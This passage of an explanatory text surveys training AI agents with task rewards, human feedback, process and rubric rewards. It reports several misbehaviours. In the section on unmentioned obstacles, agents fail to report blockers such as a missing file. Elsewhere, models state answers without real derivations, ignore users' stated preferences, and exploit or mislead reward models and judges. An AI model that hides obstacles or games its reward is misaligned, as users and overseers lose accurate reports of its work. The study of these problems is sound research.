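Sun and colleagues trained four versions of the agent with different combinations of these rewards, then tested them on vague requests. Question quality is the percentage of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session fails if the agent asks a poor question, or if it gives a wrong answer without asking anything. Respect for preferences is the percentage of sessions in which the agent complied with the user's preferences, counting only sessions in which it asked a question. Changes from the untrained model are in brackets.

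On the software task, with 488 problems, the results were:

| Rewards used in training | Task score | Question quality | Respect for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 (+18.18) | 42.45 (−1.25) | 57.43 (−11.64) |
| Task and preference | 53.35 (+14.76) | 37.75 (−5.95) | 94.21 (+25.14) |
| Task and questions | 55.48 (+16.89) | 87.15 (+43.45) | 47.25 (−21.82) |
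| All three | 56.26 (+17.67) | 75.55 (+31.85) | 89.26 (+20.19) |

On the research task, with 100 problems, they were:

| Rewards used in training | Task score | Question quality | Respect for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Task only | 25.45 (+7.25) | 39.60 (+2.00) | 48.21 (−16.55) |
| Task and preference | 23.00 (+4.80) | 44.79 (+7.19) | 77.18 (+12.42) |
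| Task and questions | 26.60 (+8.40) | 47.42 (+9.82) | 55.48 (−9.28) |
| All three | 26.63 (+8.43) | 47.69 (+10.09) | 76.85 (+12.09) |

Training on task success alone made the agent much better at both tasks, but its respect for preferences, which was not rewarded, fell clearly on both. Question quality, also unrewarded, fell slightly on one task and rose slightly on the other, and changes this small may be chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that purely task-oriented training harms interaction. The preference scores support this conclusion much better than the question scores do. Some decline in question quality may not show in the scores, because an agent that gives fewer wrong answers should score better on that measure even if its questions are no better. This agent gave many fewer wrong answers, but its question scores did not improve much.

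Respecting preferences was close to a neutral sub-goal, because the agent could have done it with almost no loss to its main goal. With all three rewards, its task score was half a point lower on software and about a point higher on research than with the task reward alone.

Rewarding an agent for asking good questions didn't reliably make it respect people's preferences. On the software task, the agent trained for success and good questions scored lower on respecting preferences than the agent trained for success alone (47.25 against 57.43). On the research task, it scored somewhat higher. These scores need to be compared with some care, however, because a person who wants no questions is counted in the average only if the agent asks one. The agents differ in how often they ask, so their averages cover different sessions.

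Commercial models can also be good at a task and poor at following preferences. On the software task, GPT-5 scored 55.83 without any of this training, almost as high as the best trained agent, but respected preferences in only 12.96% of the sessions that counted. The older GPT-4.1 scored 25.08 on the task and 53.04 on preferences. These models differ in far more than their rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap. GPT-5 also did much better on preferences in the research task, where it scored 71.36.

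### Asking more and asking better

Being allowed to ask questions didn't help the untrained model, which asked them badly, but it did help after training. In a separate comparison by Sun and colleagues, the score on vague software requests was 44.11 when the agent couldn't ask questions. The agent trained only on task success scored 56.77 when it could. It had probably learned to get useful information from the user, as one would expect if asking helps with the task.

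With all three rewards, the agent learned to distinguish vague requests from precise ones. The share of vague requests that prompted at least one question rose from half to 100% for software and from 51% to about 85% for research. The agent still seldom asked about precise requests. The average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because it asked more easy ones. Questions that the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then rarer, so the agent seems to have learned to ask questions before it learned which ones the user could answer.

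The agent trained without the question reward asked more and more questions that the user could not answer or could answer only with a lot of effort. Sun and colleagues describe this agent as lazy and too reliant on the user. They suspect that it scored lower on the task because it asked poor questions instead of finding out what was blocking its work. The agent lost no reward for using the user's effort, just as the parcel robot loses none for taking up the time of the senders it phones.

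A preliminary experiment separated the effects of the bonus and the penalties:

| Question reward | Questions per session | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalties | 4.65 | 51.39% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 89.57% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 92.72% |

Penalties accounted for most of the effect, but an agent that only loses reward for asking has a reason not to ask. With the small bonus, agents asked some useful questions again.

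### Losing a habit

The base model already complied with many preferences before training. For example, it almost always followed a test preference for questions in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. In the run without the preference reward, its compliance with that preference fell from about 1.0 to about 0.3. That run still rewarded good questions as well as task success, so the drop isn't a result of rewarding the task alone, although Sun and colleagues present it as evidence about task-only training.

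The agent hadn't practised JSON questions in either run, because that preference was one of the eight kept for testing. When compliance wasn't rewarded, its average compliance with those eight improved at first, then declined after about 100 of the 200 training steps. The agent may have gradually paid less attention to users' stated preferences in general because the ones it saw in training made no difference to its reward. When the researchers did reward compliance with the 12 training preferences, compliance with the other eight improved too. An agent can apparently learn a general habit of doing what the user asks, or lose it, from a limited set of examples.

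### Precise requests and real users

The researchers then gave the agent with all three rewards a harder job, repairing the software and passing the project's tests. It had trained only on finding the right functions. On vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per session instead of 0.1. On precise requests, where it had little to ask, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. On 100 tasks, that is a difference of about three, which may be chance, but training an agent on other things might also cause a small loss like this.

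Simulated users are patient and are given the precise request. To test whether the training helped real people, Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience for 300 sessions, 100 with each of three agents. The participants didn't know which agent they were using.

| Measure | Untrained Seed-OSS-36B | All three rewards | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
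| Problems resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The trained agent resolved hardly more problems than the untrained one, so its better rating probably came from how it worked with people. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with about 35% for the other agents, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They said it respected their preferences in 67.7% of cases, more than for either of the other agents but well below its score of 89.26 with simulated users. Some complained that its questions were generic or excessive, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more laborious questions than the other two agents, even though training had penalised them. The researchers attribute this partly to the difference between the effort the simulator estimated and the effort people felt.

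The study is evidence that rewarding collaboration helps people. But it didn't include an agent trained only on task success, so it doesn't test whether people would have noticed the harm shown in the earlier tables.

### Must asking have its own reward?

Agents in that experiment are rewarded separately for asking questions, but an agent might also learn to ask well from what happens afterward. This depends largely on how many later turns the reward takes into account. If a judge scores each reply by itself, "Which J. Smith do you mean?" earns little, because the question doesn't help until at least a turn later.

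Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. A language model played the user, and the score for a whole conversation was

task success − a penalty for length + a judge's score for interactivity

The length penalty covers the text that the user reads and writes, so this reward does account for the user's time. The best trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems than the same model prompted to ask questions (16.5% against 12.5%) and passed more coding tests (13.0% against 11.0%). Its mathematics conversations were also about a fifth shorter. Prompting alone helped a little, but it sometimes led the model to ask questions when the request was already clear.

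In CollabLLM, a model was rewarded for how its replies affected the rest of the conversation. On a document-editing task, this worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The model got no separate reward for asking questions, and learned to ask them from their effect on the conversation. But the reward depended partly on a judge's opinion of how interactive the conversation was, and a question may improve that opinion whether or not it helps with the task.

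*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for its questions and not for completing tasks such as booking a restaurant or a train. A judging model scored the questions for relevance, clarity and similar qualities, and the trained model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning and its question in the right places. In tests with simulated users, the share of tasks it completed still rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82.

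That result doesn't mean questions must have their own reward. The researchers also trained the model on pairs of conversations, one in which the agent asked a clarifying question and succeeded, and one in which it skipped the question and failed. This version completed 45.73%, practically the same. Both training sets consisted of examples where a question was needed. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't discourage needless questions, and that in other settings an agent might exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones.

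Experts' conversations contain information about when to stop as well as what to ask. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients for training. At each turn, a language model looked at the rest of the conversation and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The agent's question earned 1 if it aimed precisely at something on that list, 0.5 if it was relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a small term for format and length, the total reward was

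(1 if the agent was right to continue or stop, otherwise 0) × (1 + β × question score)

where β sets how much the question matters. If β is 1, a precise question earns 2 at the right time and nothing once the pharmacist would have stopped. The agent learned to end conversations correctly more than 92% of the time. The researchers also had to keep generic items off the list. Pharmacists often ask whether a patient is pregnant before recommending a medicine, and an agent rewarded for that question might have asked it of nearly everyone.

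Here the system was rewarded directly for asking, but the reward was based on what experts did, not on a judge's idea of a good question. Alibaba, where the researchers work, deployed the system in a live medical service. Wei and colleagues report that it had a higher task success rate there than human experts.

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) use the method closest to learning from consequences alone. They paused an agent partway through a research task, had it propose eight alternative questions, and let the run continue from each. Training then favoured the question whose continuation found more of the necessary evidence, and no model judged the wording. The agent put these questions to a search tool, not a person, so the experiment is about finding out what the user left unsaid, often without asking the user.

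After asking the same number of questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had found 89.5% of the necessary evidence on the hardest of three tests, compared with 78.3% for the same model without this training. Final success decided only 6% of the training comparisons, and the rest depended on how quickly the run gathered evidence. The researchers also ranked asking above stopping whenever evidence was missing, so even this agent didn't learn only from the consequences of its questions. It learned what to ask more readily than when to stop, and the extra evidence did little to improve its final answers.

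The researchers then tested the model, without further training, as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. In one case, a customer wanted to change the boots in a pending order but couldn't remember the order number or email address. A prompted agent asked for these details sixteen times and never made the change. The trained agent looked up the account using the customer's name and postcode, found the order and changed the boots. Across all the retail tasks, it more than doubled the success rate and asked fewer questions.

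People may not agree on what a good question is, which makes a direct reward harder to design. When two raters compared pairs of questions from this experiment, they agreed on the better one only 68% of the time, and they would often have agreed by chance. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a question pursued something the user hadn't mentioned.

All four methods rewarded something more informative than whether the agent finished its task, such as the evidence it had found or the questions an expert would have asked. The agent that Sun and colleagues trained on task success alone probably did learn to ask useful questions, so that skill may not need a separate reward. There is less reason to expect such an agent to limit how much of the user's time it takes unless the reward penalizes this, as the length penalty in CollabLLM does.

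### Obstacles that agents don't mention

A collaborator should also tell people when something has gone wrong. If an agent can't find a file and works around the problem without saying so, the user may rely on a result they would otherwise have checked.

This remains a problem in some of the strongest agents in use in late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published that November, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Its summary, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that the models left out "known obstacles" more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did.

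A reward for work that appears finished could produce this behaviour. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a report that looks complete and 0 for one that admits a gap, and spots an unreported gap 30% of the time. Leaving a gap unreported then gets an average reward of 0.7, while admitting it gets 0. But OpenAI compared finished models that may differ in many ways, so its results don't establish that the reward caused the behaviour. A change in training data or in how the models summarise their work could also be responsible.

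OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models could evidently report obstacles but often didn't unless prompted. This fix resembles the prompt in CollabLLM that told the model to ask more questions, and it works only if a developer thinks to include it.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes mostly negative feedback from users and a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company has more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". But the article also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks,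 in which Astra asked for permission before acting.

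## How does feedback supply what the task reward leaves out?

Someone comparing two reports on the same finished job will usually prefer the one that mentions a missing file, even if an automatic grader gives both full marks. Feedback adds such preferences to the reward.

A task reward doesn't distinguish between successes, or does so only by something like speed. People can distinguish them in other ways, often without being able to say exactly how. A resident can see that the parcel robot left the door open, and a reader can tell that an explanation is muddled, though neither could easily write a formula for considerate driving or clear prose. If training turns these judgements into reward, the preferred behaviour raises the agent's return, so a neutral sub-goal becomes helpful. A sub-goal that would otherwise lower the agent's return also becomes helpful if the reward from the judgements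 outweighs the loss.

For feedback to work, the agent has to show the behaviour at least occasionally, and people have to see it. The reward also has to carry over from the few cases people judge to the many they don't, which RLHF handles by training a network to predict people's judgements.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with two attempts by the agent, such as two video clips or two answers to the same question. A person says which is better. After many such comparisons, designers train a network called the reward model, which gives each attempt a number R. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to people's choices:

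P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A and B have the same R, the formula predicts an even split. If A's R is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of −log(probability the model gave to the person's choice).

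The agent then trains against the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual form of the reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty.

Take the parcel robot without discounting, so that a delivery earns 10 whether or not the robot closes the door. Residents watch 100 pairs of deliveries that differ only in the door, and prefer the closed door 80 times. The reward model has to find the gap in R that fits these choices best:

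| Gap in favour of the closed door | Predicted share who prefer it | Loss over 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 73% | 51.3 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 50.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 64.9 |

The best gap between the two values of R is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding 100 to both values would not change them.

Suppose the robot closes the door on one delivery in ten before this training, so the odds are 1 to 9. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds by exp(1.39/β). With β at 1, the odds become 4 to 9, and the robot closes the door 31% of the time. The rate is 64% with β at 0.5 and about 97% with β at 0.25. Training on the task reward alone would have left the rate at 10%.

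If closing the door lowers the robot's discounted task reward by 0.656, designers can add the feedback reward of 1.39 for a closed door, and closing it still comes out ahead by about 0.73. But they have to decide how to weight the two rewards, because the 1.39 reflects how consistently the residents chose the closed door, which isn't the same as how much they mind the draught.

### A backflip and a car that keeps level

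Earlier systems had learned rewards from human judgements, mostly in simple settings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which made the method work with deep neural networks. They asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

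Their judges watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over each pair. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did in practice. The researchers trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the residents' 80% would imply a gap of 1.61 instead of 1.39, because some of the 20 choices against the closed door would count as slips.

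They first tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm that could see the score. That algorithm struggled because an agent that drives at random seldom overtakes anyone. The judges, however, rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Feedback can therefore also help an agent find a sub-goal that the task reward favours but that the agent would rarely reach by chance.

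The researchers then taught agents behaviour for which they had no reward function. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. After roughly 1,300, an agent playing Enduro learned to stay almost exactly level with other cars for much of the time instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

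The Enduro result is the most relevant to behaviour that a task reward leaves out. Driving alongside another car takes much the same skills as passing it, but the game's score favours passing. At most a few hours of human feedback were enough to train the agent to drive alongside instead. The evidence is informal, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos. In each of these experiments, the new behaviour was the agent's whole goal, so none of them tested whether feedback can add a wanted behaviour to a separate task. Later systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and the agent trained with three rewards, did combine feedback with a task reward.

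### Marking progress in a simulated house

Two short clips are easy to compare, but two five-minute sessions are much harder when people have asked the agent for entirely different things in each. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) therefore had people compare moments within the same session.

The agent moved around a simulated house while a person gave it instructions and asked it questions. In one session, the person told it to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Other people later watched recordings and marked moments when the agent made progress or regressed, for example by picking up the roll or dropping it on the floor. They made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions.

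A positive mark means the moment after it is better than the moment before it, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies to moments as it does to clips. The reward model gives each moment a value U, and the agent's reward for a step is the change in U. As with RePro's progress rewards, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll if each drop lowers U by as much as the pickup raised it.

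All the agents first imitated recordings of people. On a test of placing one object next to another, imitation stopped improving the success rate after about 700,000 updates, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled it. In live sessions, the agent trained with both methods succeeded 89% of the time, which was about 93% of the rate people achieved in the same role. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse.

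The team also trained an agent with programmed rewards for six simple skills, such as counting and lifting objects. It did well on tests of those skills but poorly on requests from people. The poor performance could be because a program can check only a small part of what people ask for, but it could equally be because this agent practised a narrower range of tasks than the others.

The agent had little chance to learn to ask questions. During training, the person's side of the conversation came from a recording, so nobody could answer if the agent asked what an instruction meant. Even annotators who valued such questions could have done little to teach the agent when asking them helps.

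### Contests without a reward function

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is hard, but a program can tell when an agent has done it. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) planned a contest called MineRL BASALT around four Minecraft tasks that a program can't easily check. Agents had to find a cave; make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen in a village and lead a pair of animals into it; and build a village house in the style of the others without damaging the village. Teams received recordings of people doing each task but no reward function, and human judges compared videos of the finished agents.

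The organisers chose such an open-ended game because they wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, and in many test environments an agent can find the goal without it. In a typical Atari game, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity can reach a high score. *BEDD* (2023), which describes the contest's data, points out that human feedback isn't critical for identifying the task in most benchmarks for this kind of learning.

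Teams could use any method. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best three teams in the first year chose very different ones. The winners combined hand-written routines with networks trained on demonstrations and about 82,000 labelled images. The runners-up used only imitation. The third team also built a reward model, which predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but left it out of its entry because it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour.

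That failure is weaker evidence about human feedback than it might seem, because the team saved time by generating the preferences automatically instead of asking people. The automatic labels always ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, and ranked later clips above earlier ones. A reward model could predict many of these choices just by recognising human players, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

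In 2022, teams could start from OpenAI's agent that had learned Minecraft from online videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores of −1.35 for a random agent, −0.32 for a simple imitation agent, and 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert players. The winning team scored 0.73, again with a mixture of scripts and learned parts. Two teams that worked on learning from preferences scored −0.36 and −0.38, about the same as simple imitation.

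However, the organisers retrained each finalist's agents for at most four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback. At three to five seconds per comparison, ten hours allows 7,200 to 12,000 comparisons for all four tasks, while DeepMind's team had millions of marks. People could judge which waterfall or house was better, so the contests support the claim that people can recognise what they can't easily specify. They also show that training a skilled agent from such judgements can take far more feedback than a small team can collect.

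### Feedback on steps

Process feedback judges the steps an agent took, which makes credit assignment easier. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also uses it to distinguish between runs that earn the same outcome reward, by scoring whether their intermediate work meets the task's conditions and is supported by recorded evidence.

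The best-known early comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final results is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Reward models trained on these labels worked significantly better than those trained on final results, and the best system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the score now matters less than the comparison.

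Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels per task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes most later work as an attempt to get equally detailed feedback without people labelling each step. Usually a model judges the steps. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judging model looks at each action and what happened next, and the reward for the step is

outcome reward + average of the judge's scores for the step

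Adding the average of a step's scores to the outcome reward distinguishes steps that the outcome alone would reward equally. In a successful run that earns 1, a step scored 1, 1 and 0 earns 1.67, while a step scored 0 three times earns 1. Earlier work that *OpenClaw-RL* builds on found that this combination consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate computer interfaces, play text games and write code.

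Such judges mostly assess whether a step helps with the task. That makes helpful sub-goals easier to learn, but judging only progress doesn't reward steps for being readable, so designers who want readable steps have to ask for them. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a learned judge of steps can also be biased or badly calibrated, and an agent may learn to exploit it, whereas outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the program that checks answers is reliable.

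### Written criteria as rewards

Another way to tell a judge what to look for is to write it down. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a judge can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn it into a reward:

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of all the weights)

Feedback based on a single criterion, such as a correct final answer, is an ordinary task reward. Each additional criterion can cover something the task reward leaves out.

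The weights in a rubric must be chosen carefully. Gunjal and colleagues give an essential criterion a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a coding assistant's rubric makes passing the tests essential, readable code important, a comment on the change optional and breaking other features a pitfall. The weights add up to 2.9. Code that passes the tests and breaks nothing, but is unreadable and has no comment, earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, the same score as readable, commented code that breaks nothing but fails the tests. The researchers found fixed weights brittle and got their best results by showing a judging model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

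They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations and tested it on others from the same collection, HealthBench, for which doctors had written criteria.

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall scores from a judging model | 23.9% |
| Overall scores from a judging model that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
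| Criteria people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test favours rubrics, because HealthBench marks answers against criteria. Still, the table shows how much depends on what the judge knows. Even without a rubric, letting the judge see a reference answer added nearly eight points. Rubrics written without a reference answer did barely better. In a related experiment, using the same general criteria for every question, such as being concise and correct, worked less well because such criteria missed what particular questions required.

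Rubrics can also help where a program already checks the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model writes down the right result without deriving it. To find out where these results came from, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with such "miracle steps" and 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. The model had probably memorised some of the answers, and a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model remembers the answer or derives it.

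Mang and colleagues then rewarded solutions according to a rubric for each problem, which penalised unsupported jumps and other logical faults. Miracle steps became 71% less common. The researchers also gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a mathematics contest. After training on correct answers, it solved 26.7% of the problems at least once with sound reasoning, compared with 62.6% after training with rubrics.

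Rubrics have since spread to more open-ended work. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) apply expert-guided criteria to agents whose work no program can verify. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, includes a type of rubric meant to capture what users expect but never state. Such criteria come closest to covering the behaviour that task rewards miss, but a person or model still has to think of them.

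### Feedback on sub-goals

Some work is too long to judge reliably as a whole. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask what people can teach an agent if they can judge only short pieces. In their example, one policy plans the arguments of an essay and others write them out. If an essay has 20 arguments of 100 words each, a person who can't reliably judge 2,000 words may still be able to judge one argument, or the list of all 20.

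The answer depends on the form of the feedback. If people give numerical scores, they only need to score the short pieces. The agent can add up these scores to compare plans, and its total shortfall is at most roughly the sum of its shortfalls on the pieces. The reward for each piece must include a large bonus for reaching its sub-goal. Otherwise, an agent writing an essay might produce an elegant passage that the next argument doesn't follow from.

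Comparisons alone may not be enough. Suppose a reader picks the better of two versions of an argument about cost, then the better of two versions of an argument about safety. Many such choices might still not show which argument belongs in the essay. Yan and Lipton prove that the resulting loss can stay the same no matter how many comparisons of this kind people make, so the agent may also need comparisons between whole plans.

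To compare plans, the reader has to imagine how well the agent will carry them out. Assuming perfect execution is easier, but it biases the comparison because the agent's real writing is worse. Under that assumption, the part of the error bound that depends on judgements of short pieces shrinks with the fourth root of the number of judgements instead of the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as many judgements instead of 4.

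These guarantees assume that the agent can always reach its sub-goals and that somebody has chosen them well. The agent learns to do nearly as well as possible with the sub-goals it has. For example, if nobody planned an argument about safety, feedback on the other arguments won't add one.

### Why feedback has to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on and on. The early comparisons captured only part of what people wanted and didn't cover situations the agent reached later.

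Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the objective can help. In their model, a robot that pursues a fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually make people arbitrarily badly off. They then let people change the proxy at regular intervals, though it can still include only some of the attributes people care about. The key quantity is an attribute's sensitivity, roughly how much people gain per unit of resources moved into it.

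In their example of a recommendation system, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The first two have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the others 0.083, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy for now. Once all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and people should stop the system. If they notice late, when the amounts are 6, 6, 3.74 and 3.74, diversity and well-being are more sensitive. Switching the proxy to those two moves all four amounts back towards 5, and people's utility rises from 19.5 towards 20 instead of falling.

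The guarantee requires the proxy to contain the attributes that are most sensitive at the time, so people have to know what they currently care about most. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not interfere with the updates. Finally, it must be efficient, meaning that it takes resources from a missing attribute only to use them for the proxy. Without this condition, a robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes smooth trade-offs with diminishing returns.

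Even then, the theorem guarantees only improvement, not the best possible outcome. Reaching the best outcome also requires that, at each update, people put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and the robot leave all the others unchanged.

RLHF doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but experiments with repeated feedback support the same conclusion. DeepMind's team collected 55,000 sessions in which people asked the agent to build towers, and trained a new agent on the feedback. They collected another 66,000 sessions with that agent, then retrained both the reward model and the agent. The agent improved after each round, and after the second it scored better than people on this task.

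Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The agent exploited errors in its own reward model less with each round, especially when each round reused all the earlier comparisons. The gains mostly tailed off after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after four. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit of splitting training into more rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from two rounds to four would then help as much as going from one to two.

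### When other methods are enough

Collecting judgements is expensive, and designers can often get the behaviour they want for less. If people can perform the behaviour, demonstrations may be enough. The runners-up in the first BASALT contest used only imitation and came within 0.06 points of the winners, and their agent learned to stay near its finished waterfall instead of wandering off. But people can't demonstrate some behaviours, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Imitation also teaches an agent what people did but not which parts mattered, and later training on a task reward may gradually erase the behaviour.

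A hard constraint works if a program can detect every violation and people want no exceptions. The parcel robot's software could register a delivery only after a sensor detects that the door is shut. Closing the door would then be a required sub-goal, as in the airlock building, and nobody would have to decide how much delay to accept for it. But the rule would be a nuisance when a resident is holding the door for someone with a pushchair. A hard constraint also couldn't make a new house match the style of the village, because no sensor can detect whether it does.

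If people can list what they want and measure each item, a separate reward for each is enough. A program can count words in the right language or compare stated confidence with results, so neither measurement needs human judgement once a designer has chosen the formula. Anything left off the list gets no reward of its own.

Penalties for side effects suit cases where people mainly want the agent to leave things alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot doesn't change any attribute missing from its proxy, and the proxy values the other attributes as people do, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people. The robot then needs no feedback. They expect this to be hard in practice because the robot has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

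The easiest option is to tell the agent what to do. When OpenAI added instructions, its coding agent left substantially fewer obstacles unmentioned, which suggests that instructions can be enough when a model already has the ability and usually does what it is told. Damani and colleagues instructed a model to analyse its uncertainty, but this did little to improve its calibration. A model must also first learn to follow instructions, and R1-Zero followed them much less reliably than R1.

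Instructions also have to anticipate the situation. In an example from the BASALT proposal, Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, but she doesn't realise that she won't be able to pay her rent if it does. A human assistant would probably point this out before buying it. Alice could tell the software to check with her about her rent, but she can't list in advance every order she would want it to question. She or other people could recognise a good question when the assistant asks one, though, and their judgements could train it to ask in cases nobody had listed.

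## Can feedback leave gaps of its own?

People can train an assistant to ask good questions only if they can recognise good questions. Even if they can, the assistant learns from a reward model fitted to a limited number of their judgements. That model is itself a proxy, so it can have the same problems as a task reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: what people really want, what judges approve in the time they have, and what the reward model predicts the judges will approve. The residents in the parcel robot's building want no draught. Judges who watch video clips approve of a door that looks shut, and the reward model gives high scores to clips like the ones they approved. A robot that pushes the door against its frame without latching it could get a high score from the reward model and approval from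 the judges, but the residents would still feel the draught.

### A rising score and falling quality

Measuring the gap between a reward model and the people it imitates takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained a language model to score well with each smaller model, and also scored its answers with the gold model.

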